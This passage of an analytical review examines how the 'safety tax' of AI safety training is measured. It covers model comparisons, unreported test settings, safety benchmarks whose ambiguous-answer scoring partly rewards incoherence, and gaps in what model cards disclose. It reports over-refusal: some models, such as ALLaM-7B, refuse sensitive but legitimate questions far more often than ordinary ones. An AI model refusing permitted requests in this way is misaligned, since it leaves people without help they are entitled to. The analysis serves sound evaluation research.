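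Scoring only the answered questions has the opposite fault. If a model starts declining the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises even though it has learned nothing, and this can hide a real loss. Readers need the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

### Comparison with the wrong model

Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor or a rival. If safety training had lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 3 points, Microsoft's comparison with Phi-3.5-mini would not show the loss. Comparing a model with its predecessor tends to hide the tax because new models are generally better than old ones. Comparing it with a stronger rival can make the tax look larger than it is if the reader attributes the whole gap to safety training.

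*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, objects to some developers' practice of giving results only for models with safeguards already applied, because such a model looks less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. The practice also prevents readers from calculating the tax, which requires scores both with and without safeguards.

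Even with the right pair of models, a change in test settings can outweigh the safety tax, as with Llama 3.2's base and instruction-tuned scores. Ulurmak and Kurban describe experiments in which small changes to the prompt format changed Llama 2 13B's accuracy by as much as 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread between formats was 6.4 points, more than most measured safety taxes.

Published reports rarely contain enough detail to rule this out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the paper had reports from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers supplied 16.6%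 of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Scores from different organisations can also disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% differed by that much. The 51.9% figure is more relevant to someone who takes a base model's score from one report and the instruction-tuned score from another. Such differences can make the tax look larger or smaller than it is.

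### Safety scores that partly measure capability

The safety side of the comparison is also unreliable, especially for small models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, University of Kansas, 2026) tested 26 base and instruction-tuned models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, including Gemma, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2.

The study covers 741,312 answers to five sets of tests. AirBench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. SALAD-Bench has 21,318 prompts covering many kinds of harm, HarmBench has 400 that ask for harmful behaviour, and Simple Safety Tests has 100 short, obviously dangerous requests. BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias, was run with 1,000 questions per model.

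On every test except BBQ, an automated judge gave each answer 0 if it was harmful, 0.5 if it was ambiguous and 1 if it was safe. "Ambiguous" covered partial answers, gibberish and irrelevant replies. On HarmBench, it also covered any answer that neither complied nor explicitly refused, so a model that steered the user towards something harmless could lose half a point.

In a comparison of 16 of the models on HarmBench, GPT-4o labelled 55% of the answers ambiguous. Larger models, with 7 billion parameters or more, gave far fewer ambiguous answers on AirBench.

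Shaik and colleagues then kept the same answers and changed only the score for ambiguous ones, trying 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. They also tried dropping ambiguous answers from the average. The rankings on AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench changed substantially. For the 16 models on HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with a large Llama model. On Simple Safety Tests, where GPT-4o labelled only 6% of answers ambiguous, the gap averaged less than one place.

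Four models' results on AirBench show how this happens. The last three columns follow from the rounded shares in the study.

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Score, ambiguous = 0.5 | Ambiguous = 0 | Ambiguous = 1 | Ambiguous dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24% | 17% | 59% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 7% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
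| SmolLM2 1.7B | 62% | 11% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

GPT-2 Small is a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, long before companies trained chatbots to refuse. With the standard scoring, it scores better than Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta trained for safety. It ranks last of the four models if ambiguous answers count as harmful and first if they count as safe. It rarely gives harmful help because its answers are rarely coherent enough to help with anything.

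The ambiguous labels were more common when the model's text was less fluent, less coherent or less related to the prompt, and instruction-tuned models received fewer of them. A program trained on answers from 20 of the models could predict fairly well which answers from the other six would be labelled ambiguous. This is good evidence that the safety score partly measures how well a model writes.

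BBQ needs no judge, but it had a similar problem. A small DeepSeek reasoning model often replied with a word such as "Okay" instead of A, B or C, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A reader could easily mistake this failure to follow the format for severe social bias.

The direction of the bias in estimates of the safety tax depends on the score given to ambiguous answers. If that score is 0.5 or above, models gain safety points for incoherent answers. The weakest models would then look safe and some better ones would look dangerous, so a plot of safety against capability would suggest a trade-off. If the score is 0, models gain safety points for fluency, and the same plot could hide a real trade-off.

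Nobody checked the ambiguous answers by hand, so the study can't show which of these models is safest. Its SALAD-Bench results are also weaker than the rest, because the benchmark's judge gives a probability of harm, which Shaik and colleagues divided into three bands with different cut-offs for each model. Neither point affects the main finding, since the AirBench and HarmBench rankings change by arithmetic alone.

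Their proposed correction is less convincing. They multiply the average score by the share of answers that were not ambiguous:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S\,(1 - A)$$

Here *S* is the average score and *A* is the share of ambiguous answers. The formula penalises incoherence, but it can rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. On HarmBench, the small chat model Danube2 gave harmful answers to 51% of prompts, the highest rate in the study, yet it rises 14 places under the formula and overtakes GPT-2 Small, which gave harmful answers to 1%. Shaik and colleagues say that the adjusted score isn't a calibrated measure of safety. They also recommend reporting the ambiguous share separately, which is simpler and better.

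### Whether the loss is inevitable

These errors help explain why two reviews of the research treat the safety tax differently. Wang and colleagues define the loss as inevitable and add that methods for reducing it still leave a slight loss. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

Wang and colleagues cite three main pieces of evidence. The first is a study by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. That method trains a model for much more than safety, so the result shows an alignment tax but may not show a safety tax. The second is the 32-billion-parameter experiment by Huang and colleagues. They do call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for the sequence they tested, in which safety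 training follows reasoning training. The third is a paper that proposes a training method for reducing the tax.

The survey also limits its discussion to safety training applied to models that a developer has already released. All the losses that Sun and colleagues measured came from that setting. But mixing safety data into Tülu 3's original fine-tuning didn't lower its benchmark average, and this counterexample refutes the claim that a loss in benchmark scores is inevitable.

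Tülu 3 may well have lost something that the benchmarks didn't measure, since the comparison has no separate figure for over-refusal. But over-refusal doesn't look like a fixed or unavoidable effect of making a model safer. Zahraei and colleagues calculated how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than ordinary ones. The difference reached 37.6 percentage points for ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-language model, and was close to zero for GPT-5, which also gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions. Across 17 models of known size, the number of parameters did not predict the difference. These are comparisons between different models, so they can't show what any one model lost.

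The evidence therefore favours Ulurmak and Kurban's position. Their discussion of the tax is short, and several of the studies they cite concern other side effects of optimisation, so it doesn't prove that safety training leaves capability intact. Some experiments have found large losses. But whether a particular model lost capability has to be measured, and a definition that presupposes a loss encourages readers to blame safety training for any score that fell.

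### What developers would have to disclose

Existing model cards provide far too little information to support such measurements. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) finds that most of the cards it examines discuss bias and limitations, but few describe how the developer tested for harmful output. *EvalCards* (2025) attributes this partly to the standard template, which has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

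Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for words related to safety. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of these words than cards for Qwen. But a word count is weak evidence of disclosure. The most common category was information security, and its search terms included "capabilities" and "availability", which could also appear in promotional text for any model. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 discusses safety at length but gives no safety score for either model.

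Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that would usefully record whether the developer compared the model's safety with that of the base model. But the card leaves out performance benchmarks unrelated to safety, makes numerical safety results optional and has no field for refusals of harmless requests, so a developer could complete all of it without revealing a safety tax.

Other proposals cover more of what is missing:

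| Source of error | Disclosure that would remove it | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Results for every serious candidate, and a fresh test of the one released | Ulurmak and Kurban: register tests in advance and keep null results |
| Benchmarks that miss the loss | Over-refusal and long-text scores beside knowledge and maths | *Defensive Refusal Bias*: report refusals of legitimate requests |
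| Refusals scored as ignorance | Separate shares for correct, wrong and declined answers | None of these proposals asks for all three |
| Wrong model or changed settings | Scores for the same model without safety data, with identical settings | *STREAM (ChemBio)* on safeguards; Reuel and colleagues on settings |
| Safety scores that measure capability | Separate shares for harmful, ambiguous and safe answers | Shaik and colleagues |

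Reuel and colleagues' system gathers published results automatically, which makes it more practical than forms that developers must fill in by hand and have seldom adopted. It can flag when two scores came from different settings, but it can't supply a score that nobody published.

Ulurmak and Kurban come closest to a usable format. They ask for one table for any defence against jailbreaks, listing harmful answers, usefulness on harmless tasks, over-refusal, the number of attempts an attacker was allowed, checks on the judge, the computation required and the exact model version. A developer could adapt it to safety training with one row for the released model and another for a model with the same post-training but no safety data. If a second training run were too expensive, rows for two rejected candidates with different amounts of safety data would still show which way the capability scores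 moved.
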